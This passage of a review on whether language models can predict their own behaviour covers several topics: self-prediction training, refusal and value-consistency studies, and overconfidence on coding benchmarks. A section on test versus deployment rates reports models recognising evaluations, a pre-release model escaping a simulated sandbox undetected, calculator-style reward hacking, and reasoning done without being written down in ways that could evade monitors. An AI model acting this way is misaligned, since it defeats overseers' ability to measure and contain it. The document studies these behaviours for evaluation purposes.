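If models lack information about their own behavior, an obvious remedy is to train them on it. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four open models. They first measured how often each model answered "yes" to sets of yes-or-no questions covering 151 categories of behavior. They then showed the model several example questions and trained it to predict how many out of 100 similar ones it would answer with "yes", using its own measured rate as the correct answer.

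The researchers then tested the models on 40 categories that they had kept out of training. The task was to predict how much more often a model affirms a behavior when affirming it means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". Because fine-tuning changes the weights, they measured this gap again after training.

| Model | Before training: predictions with own behavior | After training: predictions with re-measured behavior | After training: predictions with the original behavior | Change in the gap |
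|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The first three columns of numbers are correlations. Llama's behavior drifted most, and its score depends heavily on which version of the model counts as "itself". Its predictions correlated at 0.93 with the tuned model's behavior but only at 0.74 with the original model's behavior, which supplied the training data. Gemma's behavior hardly drifted, so the choice of version makes almost no difference to its score.

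Blandfort and Pawar warn that accuracy against the original behavior overstates self-knowledge, and say the tuned Llama partly describes the model it used to be. Qwen fits that description better, because its predictions match its old behavior more closely than its new behavior. For Llama, scoring against the old behavior would make the tuned model look worse at self-prediction than it is. DeepSeek drifted least but was also the least accurate after training, so low drift makes the scores against old and new behavior agree without making either high.

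Training a model to describe its behavior also changes that behavior, because the same weights produce both. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Let $b(s)$ be the true rate at which a model gives way after training to state the rate $s$, and suppose that $b(s) = 0.10 + 0.5s$. If the original model gives way 30% of the time and is trained to say so, its rate becomes 25%. If the original model is instead trained to say 25%, its rate becomes 22.5%. Each further round halves the remaining distance to 20%, where the stated and actual rates agree. If the slope were steeper than 1, each round would move further from agreement. The published experiment ran one round, so it doesn't show whether repeated training would converge for real models.

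Drift can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. On DiscrimEval, an evaluation of demographic gaps, training raised the correlation between Llama's self-predictions and its behavior by 0.22. But the average behavior of other models also became a better predictor of Llama's behavior, by 0.13, because Llama had become more like them. For Gemma, the corresponding gains were 0.41 and 0.12, so growing similarity to other models can explain a smaller share of its improvement.

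### Test rates and deployment rates

A model can also behave differently in a test and in real use without any change to its weights, if it recognizes the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored.

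Suspicion alone doesn't distort a test. Let $a$ be a model's rate of misbehavior when it suspects a test and $b$ its rate when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share $s_T$ of test runs and a share $s_D$ of deployment runs, and the runs are otherwise alike, then

$$\text{deployment rate} - \text{test rate} = (s_T - s_D)(b - a).$$

With $s_T = 0.96$, $s_D = 0.01$ and invented rates of $a = 5\%$ and $b = 30\%$, the misbehavior rate is 6% in the test and almost 30% in deployment. A model that correctly predicted its deployment rate would appear to overstate its misbehavior by about 24 percentage points. If $a$ and $b$ were equal, the suspicion would not change either rate.

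Evaluators can only estimate these quantities, often by reading the model's written reasoning. That method may become less reliable, because a model that can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down might also suspect a test without mentioning it. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, could solve some mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

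The same concern applies to Blandfort and Pawar's results, in which Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never misbehaved in the scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and lethal inaction. They acknowledge that this could mean the models had detected the test. A model that predicted a misbehavior rate of 0 would match its test results exactly but might still be wrong about its behavior in deployment.

Evaluators may also deliberately test a system that differs from the released one. AISI tested whether the pre-release Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, could escape a weakly protected simulated sandbox. The model refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, which is about 16% of all runs. These rates don't predict how often the public product would escape.

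*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) tries to estimate deployment rates more directly. The method takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes everything after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Graders then count the misbehavior. The models seemed to identify these simulations as tests about as often as they did real conversations, and much less often than they did traditional evaluations.

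For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the real rates. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. For the 13 kinds of misbehavior whose real rate had changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 and the existing tests in 7. Across three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, a figure raised by the very wide range between common and rare kinds of misbehavior. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor worked about as well overall, though the simulation did better where rates had changed substantially.

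The largest error was for a form of reward hacking called calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the source of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Let $R_{\text{old}}$ and $R_{\text{new}}$ be its simulated rates on the predecessor's conversations and on its own, and let $R_{\text{real}}$ be its real rate. Then

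$$\frac{R_{\text{old}}}{R_{\text{real}}} = \frac{R_{\text{old}}}{R_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{R_{\text{new}}}{R_{\text{real}}}.$$

The first factor on the right measures the effect of using older conversations, and the second measures the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The second factor contributed most to the biggest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is strong evidence that the surrounding system matters, because the sampling software and the behavior of the tools differed while the weights were the same and the conversations came from the same deployment.

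At these rates, a prediction of 0 can be right about deployment and badly wrong about a test. If a behavior occurs in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, the correct whole-number answer to "how many out of 100?" is 0, and an answer of 1 would be about 28 times too high. A benchmark designed to provoke the same behavior might find it in 30% of runs. An evaluator who wants a forecast for deployment has to ask for one explicitly, on a scale fine enough to distinguish behavior that is rare from behavior that never occurs.

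## How much does the result depend on the definition of the behavior and the answer options?

An evaluator who has matched the situations and the system still has to define the behavior and choose which answers the model may give. Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter to a landlord, and the assistant says it won't write threats but drafts a firm complaint instead. If the assistant had predicted that it would refuse, whether its prediction was right depends on whether the definition of refusal covers this response.

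### Predicting refusals

Gondil assembled 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, at five levels of harm from plainly safe to plainly harmful. Adding two paraphrases of each request made 900 wordings. Four models, all since superseded, read each wording, predicted whether they would refuse it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then answered the same wording in a separate conversation. Llama also received some extra wordings. An automated classifier labeled each reply a full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals.

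| Model | Accuracy | $d'$ | Criterion | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 0.048 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 0.216 |

Llama's low accuracy comes from its leaning toward predicting refusal, since its $d'$ is close to those of the Claude models. Llama was right about 98.9% of the requests it consistently refused, but only 68.7% of those it consistently answered, which means it wrongly expected to refuse nearly a third of them. With the same $d'$ and no leaning toward either answer, it would have been right about 95% of the time. (The published figures don't fit together exactly. Llama's $d'$ and criterion imply that it wrongly expected to refuse 22% of the requests it answered, not 31%, but Sonnet 4.5's figures imply only about 3%.)

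Llama's confidence ratings didn't help identify its errors. The predictions to which it gave the highest confidence rating were correct 76.3% of the time, below its overall accuracy. Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest rating to 85.4% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct.

Much of the accuracy comes from easy requests. Gondil gives refusal rates of 0.3% for the middle level of harm, labeled borderline, and 57% for the level above it. If a model also answered everything at the two safest levels and refused everything at the most harmful one, a rule that predicted refusal at the top two levels would be right about 93% of the time, as often as Sonnet 4's predictions were. Writing requests that it would refuse seems harder for a model, even a newer one. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), asking Claude Opus 5 to write questions that it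 would refuse produced far fewer usable ones than generating questions from examples and screening them by the same rule.

Accuracy also fell sharply on boundary requests, which a model refused in some runs but not others.

| How often the model refused the request | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
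| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

This kind of drop is hard to avoid. Each request has three wordings and the model replies once to each, so a boundary request is one it refused once or twice. Always predicting the more common outcome for each of these requests would be right two times out of three. GPT-5.2 did about that well, and the Claude models did somewhat better.

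Gondil also reports that $d'$ falls at the boundary. For GPT-5.2 it drops from 1.78 on requests in the 0–20% group to 0.51 in the 20–40% group, but the 1.78 is an artifact of the formula. With three replies per request, the 0–20% group contains no refusals, so it has no hit rate. To avoid infinite values, Gondil adds half a hit and one refusal to the counts, which sets the hit rate at 50% when there are no refusals. GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted refusal in 3.6% of these runs. A hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 3.6% give a $d'$ of 1.80, nearly the published figure. The 1.78 therefore doesn't measure whether the model can distinguish refusals from answers, and the size of the drop means little.

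Three replies per request are also too few to support Gondil's inference that models are rarely undecided. Gondil based this on finding almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, but three replies can't produce a rate in that range. If a model refused a request exactly half the time, all three replies would agree in a quarter of cases, and the request would look clear-cut.

One reply to each of three wordings also can't show whether a model changed its decision because of the wording or by chance. Chance does play a part in small models. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts repeatedly through four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. At temperature 1, five runs of the same wording produced different labels for 13 to 24% of prompts, although inconsistent grading caused some of these changes. A model sees the exact wording it will later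 answer, so it could in principle predict every boundary case if the wording makes the difference, but not if chance does. Repeating each wording many times would distinguish the two explanations.

### What counts as a refusal

Gondil then scored the same predictions and replies again, counting only full refusals as refusals. Accuracy changed by 15 to 32 points for the Claude and GPT models and by 0.3 points for Llama. GPT-5.2 dropped from 88.9% to 56.8% while Llama stayed near 79.7%, so Llama now ranked above GPT-5.2. A fall of 32.1 points over 900 replies means at least 289 of GPT-5.2's replies were partial refusals. Llama usually either refused outright or complied, so counting partial refusals differently barely changed its accuracy.

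The models were asked "Will you refuse to answer this request?", but the question did not define refusal. Their predictions fit the broad definition much better, which suggests that they used the word broadly. But if an evaluator picks whichever definition gives the highest accuracy, the predictions help determine the standard they are scored against. It would be better to put the definition in the question, or to ask the model which of the four labels its reply will receive.

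Even under the broad definition, graders could classify some replies differently. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 16 models' replies to 200 harmful prompts by what each reply provided, regardless of how the model described it. They found that 17% of replies complied fully, 4% complied partially and 77% didn't comply. (Safety filters blocked most of the rest.) In 39% of the refusals, the model also gave substantive help of a safer kind. Li and colleagues count these replies as noncompliance, but a grader with a "partial refusal" category might put them there. Two of the researchers used detailed written definitions and agreed on how to classify the action in all 100 replies they both coded.

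Larsen's judges had much shorter definitions of refusal, partial answer and compliance. Two judge models agreed on 89.1% of replies, and they most often disagreed over whether a reply was a refusal or a partial answer. Across the four models, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label over 20 runs. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals. More than half of the apparent inconsistency can therefore come from having a separate category for partial answers. A model that correctly predicted it would never fully comply with a prompt could look unreliable just because its refusals varied in how much help they offered.

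### Letting models answer "it depends"

The answer options can matter as much as the definition. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 24 models with the values behind their choices. The study didn't ask the models to predict those choices, but fixed answer options could affect self-predictions too.

To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked each model which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority, and covered every pair from a list of 16. To measure choices, they had each model pick one of two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. Each action was labeled with the values that support it, so a choice counted as a win for some values and a loss for others. The researchers ranked the 16 values by each method and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

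| Stated preferences | Choices in dilemmas | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Two options | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Two options | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

If a model has no firm preference between privacy and creativity but is given only those two options, something trivial, such as their order, may determine its choice. Such choices add noise to the ranking. When the neutral options were available, models chose them for between 48% and 100% of the value pairs, and the researchers ranked the values from the remaining answers.

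When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models gave them most of the time, which left few choices for ranking the values. The researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model that was neutral 98% of the time would have only 60 dilemmas left for ranking 16 values. With so few, chance can easily make the correlation negative, since the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 16 values has a standard deviation of about 0.26.

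The answer options also affected whether the study found a link between capability and consistency. The researchers had Epoch Capabilities Index scores for 16 of the models. When only the stated preferences allowed neutral answers, more capable models had more consistent rankings, with a correlation of 0.58. The correlation was −0.2 with two options throughout and −0.04 with neutral answers allowed throughout, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

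Dropping neutral answers probably removes some noise, but it also selects the easier cases. The score then measures only how well a model's firmest preferences match its choices, and which preferences are firmest differs between models. Dropping neutral answers can also distort the ranking of a model's values. Suppose a model is decisive about privacy only when the alternative is creativity or adaptability, and it prefers privacy both times. Privacy then has a win rate of 100% and ranks above truthfulness, which won 12 of 14 decisive comparisons.

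A neutral answer can also be correct. If a model answers that the priority between privacy and truthfulness depends on the case, and then favors each in half of the relevant dilemmas, it has described its choices well but gets no credit in the score. Mahajan and colleagues recommend that future measures account for neutral answers explicitly instead of discarding them.

The existing data would allow a more direct test of the noise explanation. For each model, researchers could split the answers from the two-option version into those about pairs on which the model was later decisive and those about pairs on which it was later neutral. If only the answers about decisive pairs match the choices in the dilemmas, noise is a good explanation for the low correlation.

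Bias tests provide some evidence that the answers left after abstention are not a fair sample. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) made ten open models choose between two options, one of which fitted a gender stereotype, when the text gave no basis for choosing either. They then added "Prefer not to answer" as a third option. Their bias score is the gap, in percentage points, between how often a model chose each of the original options. On the StereoSet test, no model abstained more than 20% of the time, and the scores moved by less than 6 points. On the BBQ test, models abstained 80 to 99.7% of the time, and the score among the remaining choices fell by more than 5 points for nine of the ten models, including a drop from 34 to 5 for Qwen3.6-35B.

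Marcuzzi and colleagues call the effect of the neutral option marginal, which is fair for StereoSet but not for BBQ. If models had abstained at random, their remaining choices should have been about as biased as before.

### Subtracting a rate from a rating

Some evaluators compare numbers that measure different things. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, asked 24 models to rate their agreement with 15 statements about altruism from 1 to 7. The average was 5.65, which Andric converted to $(5.65-1)/6 = 77.5\%$. The models also advised a friend in 17 scenarios, three times each, and had to choose between a selfish and an altruistic option. They chose the altruistic one 65.6% of the time. Andric called the 11.9-point difference overconfidence and found a gap of more than 5 points in 75% of the models.

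The percentages all run from 0 to 100 but measure different things. Like the impulsiveness ratings that Taubenfeld and colleagues collected, the 5.65 measures agreement with statements (for example, that promoting altruism is central to an assistant's role), not a predicted frequency. In one scenario the choice is between keeping all of $100 and donating all of it, and in another it is between waiting for help and swimming out to a drowning stranger. A model that values helping others can still advise a friend not to swim out.

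The choice rate depends heavily on which scenarios are in the test, because each of the 17 accounts for about 6 percentage points. If Andric had replaced two scenarios in which models always gave selfish advice with two in which they always gave altruistic advice, the gap would have disappeared. The rate also depends on the answer options. In a pilot with a balanced third option, every model chose it every time, so the altruistic option would have scored 0%.

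A model could also get a high rating by agreeing with every statement. Twelve of the 15 statements favor altruism and three oppose it, with the scores for those three reversed. A model that strongly agreed with all 15 would average $(12 \times 7 + 3 \times 1)/15 = 5.8$, or 80%, which is higher than the average model scored. Andric lists a tendency to agree with positive statements as one possible cause of the gap.

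An evaluator can still use the data to test whether models that rate themselves as more altruistic give more altruistic advice, because that comparison doesn't require a common unit. The correlation was 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.66, so the study doesn't settle whether they do. Repeating both measures on a new version of a model could also show that its self-description had changed while its advice had not. But a difference of zero doesn't mean that a model's self-rating matches its advice, so subtracting one from the other can't identify which models are overconfident. Andric also recommends asking models to predict their own behavior in the domain of the test. A question such as "In how many of these 17 scenarios would you recommend the altruistic option?" would give a prediction in the same unit as the test result, so an evaluator could subtract one from the other.

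### The most common behavior and its rate

Two questions about the same behavior can need different scores. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents carry out everyday tasks such as planning a trip. They defined 23 aspects of behavior, each with three to five labels. For example, an agent may ask the user questions before its first substantive answer, after it, at both points or never. Each model did 86 tasks three times with a simulated user, and a judge model labeled its behavior. The researchers then asked 14 of the models multiple-choice questions about what they usually do, and told them not to describe an ideal assistant. They asked each question ten times, varying the order of the options.

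A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behavior on 50.9% of the aspects, compared with 33.3% for random answers. The models' answers matched the most common behaviors of the other 13 models almost as often, at 48.7%.

Song and colleagues also compared the full distribution of a model's ten answers with the distribution of its behavior. Their similarity score is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The models averaged 0.479, while random answers would average 0.581. Because the models never estimated a rate, this result doesn't show that they estimate their own rates worse than chance.

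Suppose an agent asks questions only before its first answer in 60% of tasks, only afterward in 20% and never in 20%. Asked ten times what it usually does, it correctly chooses "before" every time. Its answers are therefore distributed 100%, 0% and 0%, and their similarity to its actual behavior is 0.60. An agent with the same behavior that spread its answers evenly over the three options would score 0.73, higher than the agent that correctly identified its most common behavior. The researchers acknowledge that repeatedly choosing a typical behavior may not reproduce how often it occurs. To test whether the agent knows these rates, they would have to ask it in what share of tasks it does each thing.

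The same distinction applies to the individual errors. Every model said, every time, that it explains the conflict and offers an alternative when a user's requirements conflict. On average, models did this in 42.8% of the relevant cases. With four possible labels, that can still be a model's most common behavior, so the answer may be right for some of them. All 14 models also said most often, with a tie in one case, that they admit their mistake when a user points out a problem. They did this in 22.9% of cases on average, and it was the most common behavior of only one model, so for most models the answer was wrong even about their most common behavior, which is what the question asked for.

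A preference for flattering answers could explain that error, but not every error. In 68% of answers, models said that they apply a user's requirements inconsistently from one revision to the next, but they did so in only 27% of the relevant cases.

Agreement also depends on how finely the labels divide the behavior. Models said in 91.4% of self-reports that they ask the user questions both before and after their first substantive answer, but they did so in 15.9% of tasks. If the only labels were "asks" and "doesn't ask", the same self-reports would also count as correct for an agent that usually asks questions only before that answer.

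## Are models wrong about their own chances of success?

To predict whether it will refuse a request, a model has to foresee its reply. To predict whether it will answer a question correctly, it also has to judge whether the grader will accept that reply. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$, and let $g(a)$ be 1 if the grader accepts that answer and 0 if not. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,g(a).$$

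A model can predict $\pi$ perfectly and still be badly wrong about its success rate. Suppose it treats Sydney as the capital of Australia and gives that answer in 98 runs out of 100. It may predict those 98 answers correctly and therefore predict a 98% success rate, when its true rate is at most 2%. The error is about the capital, so the prediction would have been perfect if the evaluator had asked only what the model would answer. A grading error can also make a reasonable prediction of success look overconfident, for example if the model answers "Canberra" and the grading program accepts only "Canberra, ACT".

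"Overconfident" can refer to three different errors. Overestimation is expecting a higher score than you get, overplacement is ranking yourself too high compared with others, and overprecision is being too sure that your estimate is right. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* describes a study by Don Moore that measures all three. In the study, people and language models guess how others answered survey questions, then estimate their own and others' performance.

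Suppose a model scores 60 on a quiz where other models average 65. If it predicted 70 for itself and 50 for the others, it overestimated its score by 10 points. It also overplaced itself by 25 points, because it predicted a 20-point lead but finished 5 points behind. If it assigns 90% probability to scoring within 2 points of its prediction, but such ranges contain its score only half the time, it is overprecise.

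Most research on models measures overestimation, which shows up as a positive signed bias. Variengien found that recent models underestimate their general capability, but models usually overestimate their chances of success on particular tasks.

The usual measure of discrimination here is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Luck limits this score too. If the true success rate is 90% on half the tasks and 30% on the other half, even a forecaster that states these rates exactly scores only 0.81 when each task is run once.

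### Training a model to predict "I know"

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict the probability that they could answer a question, before proposing any answer. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each question, they drew 30 answers at temperature 1. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies labeled "know" and 10 labeled "don't know". They trained with the log score, a proper scoring rule, so the best prediction for that question was two thirds.

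P(IK) is a success rate under one sampling setup, and it can be high even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Owain Evans gave the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would answer correctly about 75% of the time.

On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. With training on trivia alone, its AUROC on other tasks was 0.93 for arithmetic, 0.69 for writing Python functions and 0.61 for LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the missing last word of a passage. The model was mostly underconfident on new tasks, and it gave low probabilities to nearly all the LAMBADA questions. Training on LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python as well raised its LAMBADA AUROC to 0.85.

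The Brier scores in this study understate how well the models learned their target. Kadavath and colleagues trained the models to predict the share of their answers to a question that would be correct, but for scoring they converted each share to 1 if it was above half and 0 otherwise. On a question that a model gets right 60% of the time, the correct prediction of 0.6 therefore gets a Brier score of 0.16, while an exaggerated prediction of 1 gets a perfect score of 0.

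### Asking chat models about coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude chat models without training them to predict their own success. The researchers showed each model 1,140 short Python problems and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. The model then tried to solve the problem in a separate conversation. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a model that could reason first might solve the problem before making its prediction.

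Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that failing after a prediction of success would be very costly. Most could tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones better than chance. Overestimation shrank steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, and the stronger Claude models also seemed better at telling which problems they could solve. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

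In another experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models, all since superseded, worked as agents on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls (commands it runs on the computer), and after each one it estimated its chance of fixing the bug. The prompt said the aim was accurate estimates rather than success, so it would have been odd for a model to reply with a statement of policy instead of a prediction.

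All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about the task. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made them better at telling successes from failures. But their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and in the later steps they were worse at telling the two apart than when they started. Most of the OpenAI models got better at this as they worked. Models that reasoned before answering were no better than the others.

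### Reviewing a patch and looking for bugs

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks require changes to about four files on average. One agent wrote a patch, and other agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success. One estimated before the work started and could read the code but not run it. Another estimated after reviewing the finished patch. A third also reviewed the patch but was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

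| Model | Actual success | Stated before the work | Stated for the finished patch | Stated after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

GPT's 73% estimate judges finished work, so its 70% estimate from before the work is the one to compare with other self-predictions. Both are about twice the actual success rate. All nine sets of estimates had Brier scores of 0.26 or worse, so answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25, would have beaten them all.

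Seeing the patch didn't help the agents tell successes from failures. AUROC fell for all three models, from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 afterward for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini, though none of these drops is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success before the work because the fix required an exact setting name that would be hard to guess. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

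Looking for bugs lowered all three models' estimates and improved their calibration, but the reason for the improvement differed. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that didn't, so it became about equally more pessimistic about both. A standard statistical correction of its original estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after looking for bugs. But with an AUROC of only 0.58, the corrected estimates are probably all close to the average success rate and therefore of little use for judging any one patch. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on bad patches and 8 on good ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. If real, these differences would mean that looking for bugs helped both models tell good patches from bad, but with so few successes neither difference is statistically significant.

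Agents that reviewed work in progress became less confident over time. Between the first and third quarters of the task, the average estimated chance of success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude, leaving Claude's estimate below its actual success rate. The drop was about as large on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. This looks like the opposite of what Barkan and colleagues saw in the Sonnet models, but those models judged their own progress, while here a separate agent read the record of the work and was instructed to consider signs of confusion.

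A comparison on 25 tasks gives a rough estimate of overplacement. GPT rated its own patches 23 points above Gemini's, and Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points above its own. GPT's actual lead on all 100 tasks was 13 points. If the 25 tasks were typical, GPT overplaced itself by about 10 points and Gemini underplaced itself by about 6. Both errors are small compared with the overestimates of 38 and 55 points.

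### Could the models have meant something else by "success"?

A programmer who says she can fix a bug usually means that the program will work afterward, but the benchmark counts a patch as successful if it passes tests that the agent can't see. The prompt excerpts that Kaddour and colleagues published ask for the probability of "success" or that the patch is correct, and they don't mention hidden tests, the number of attempts or a budget. For the short problems, Barkan and colleagues specified one attempt but didn't mention tests. They told their agents about the 70 tool calls but waited until the agents had finished to say that the code would be tested.

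The difference matters because some of the hidden tests are flawed. OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench Pro and found tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post reporting an audit of the whole benchmark, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, partly because some tests require the exact class names that the original programmers chose.

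To estimate how much of the gap this explains, suppose that 30% of the tasks reject every correct patch, and that a model fixes those bugs as often as the others. Its true rate of correct patches is its measured rate divided by 0.7, which is 50% for GPT, 31% for Gemini and 39% for Claude. For finished patches, GPT's overestimate shrinks from 38 points to 23, Gemini's from 55 to 46, and Claude's from 34 to 22. Even if the models had written correct patches for all the flawed tasks, overestimates of 8, 25 and 4 points would remain. That is unlikely, since these models fail many tasks with sound tests.

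Bad tests explain the weak discrimination much less well. Under the same 30% assumption, a reviewer that perfectly recognized GPT's correct patches but knew nothing about the tests would have an AUROC of 0.88, compared with GPT's 0.58.

The agents in Barkan and colleagues' study faced a similar problem. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI reports auditing 27.6% of the benchmark, choosing tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. An agent that expected to fix those bugs may sometimes have been right even though the tests rejected its solution.

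A model might also think of success as something it could manage given enough tries. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave each model 32 attempts at each task, which makes it possible to check this. The tasks involve working at a command line, and each model stated its chance of success after reading only the task description. They used two benchmarks, TBLite and the harder TB2.1.

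| Model and benchmark | Stated chance | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, TBLite | 86% | 73% | 92% |
| Tmax-9B, TBLite | 77% | 55% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TBLite | 80% | 42% | 85% |
| Tmax-9B, TB2.1 | 56% | 32% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TB2.1 | 63% | 22% | 56% |

In four of the five rows, the stated chance lies between the success rate with one attempt and the rate with 32. A model estimating its chance of success over several attempts could have given such numbers without overestimating itself. That explanation fails for Qwen on TB2.1, where its stated chance exceeded its success rate even with 32 attempts. On one task about a web server's login tokens, Qwen's stated chance was 88%, but it failed all 32 times. GLM-5.2, a much larger model, gave the same estimate and succeeded 26 times.

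Barkan and colleagues ran one more experiment, whose results are harder to explain another way. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to write Python functions. The model earned $1 if its code passed every test case and lost $1 if it failed any. In the prompt, the researchers explained these rules and told the model it had one attempt, with no written reasoning. Before deciding whether to accept a contract, the model stated its chance of success. The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, so that on average a model could solve half the tasks it was offered.

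Every model's stated chance of success averaged more than 50%, even on the ninth contract. The first few estimates could be too high because the researchers chose a harder mix of tasks than the full benchmark. If a model solves 60% of the full benchmark, 60% is a sensible estimate until it has evidence that the mix is harder. Tasks that every model failed may also be more likely to have faulty tests. But the models saw the result of each contract they accepted, and the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. They should therefore have lowered their estimates as they kept failing, even if they didn't know why.

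Some models learned to act more cautiously. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the time by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero, the expected profit from accepting every contract. The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since their ability to tell good contracts from bad ones barely improved. Their choices were consistent with the high probabilities they stated.

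A different reading of "success" could therefore explain a large part of the overestimation in the SWE-bench studies, perhaps a third or more for GPT and Claude. It can't explain Gemini's 99%, the weak discrimination, or the contract results.

### What trained confidence tracks

Training can make models' confidence far more accurate, but Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* that what a model learns depends on how familiar the questions are. They trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them, then tested the models on topics kept out of training. The average correlation between the models' predictions and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterward. The researchers used different methods for the two figures. They had the untrained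 models write down a number but read the trained models' predictions from their internal activity.

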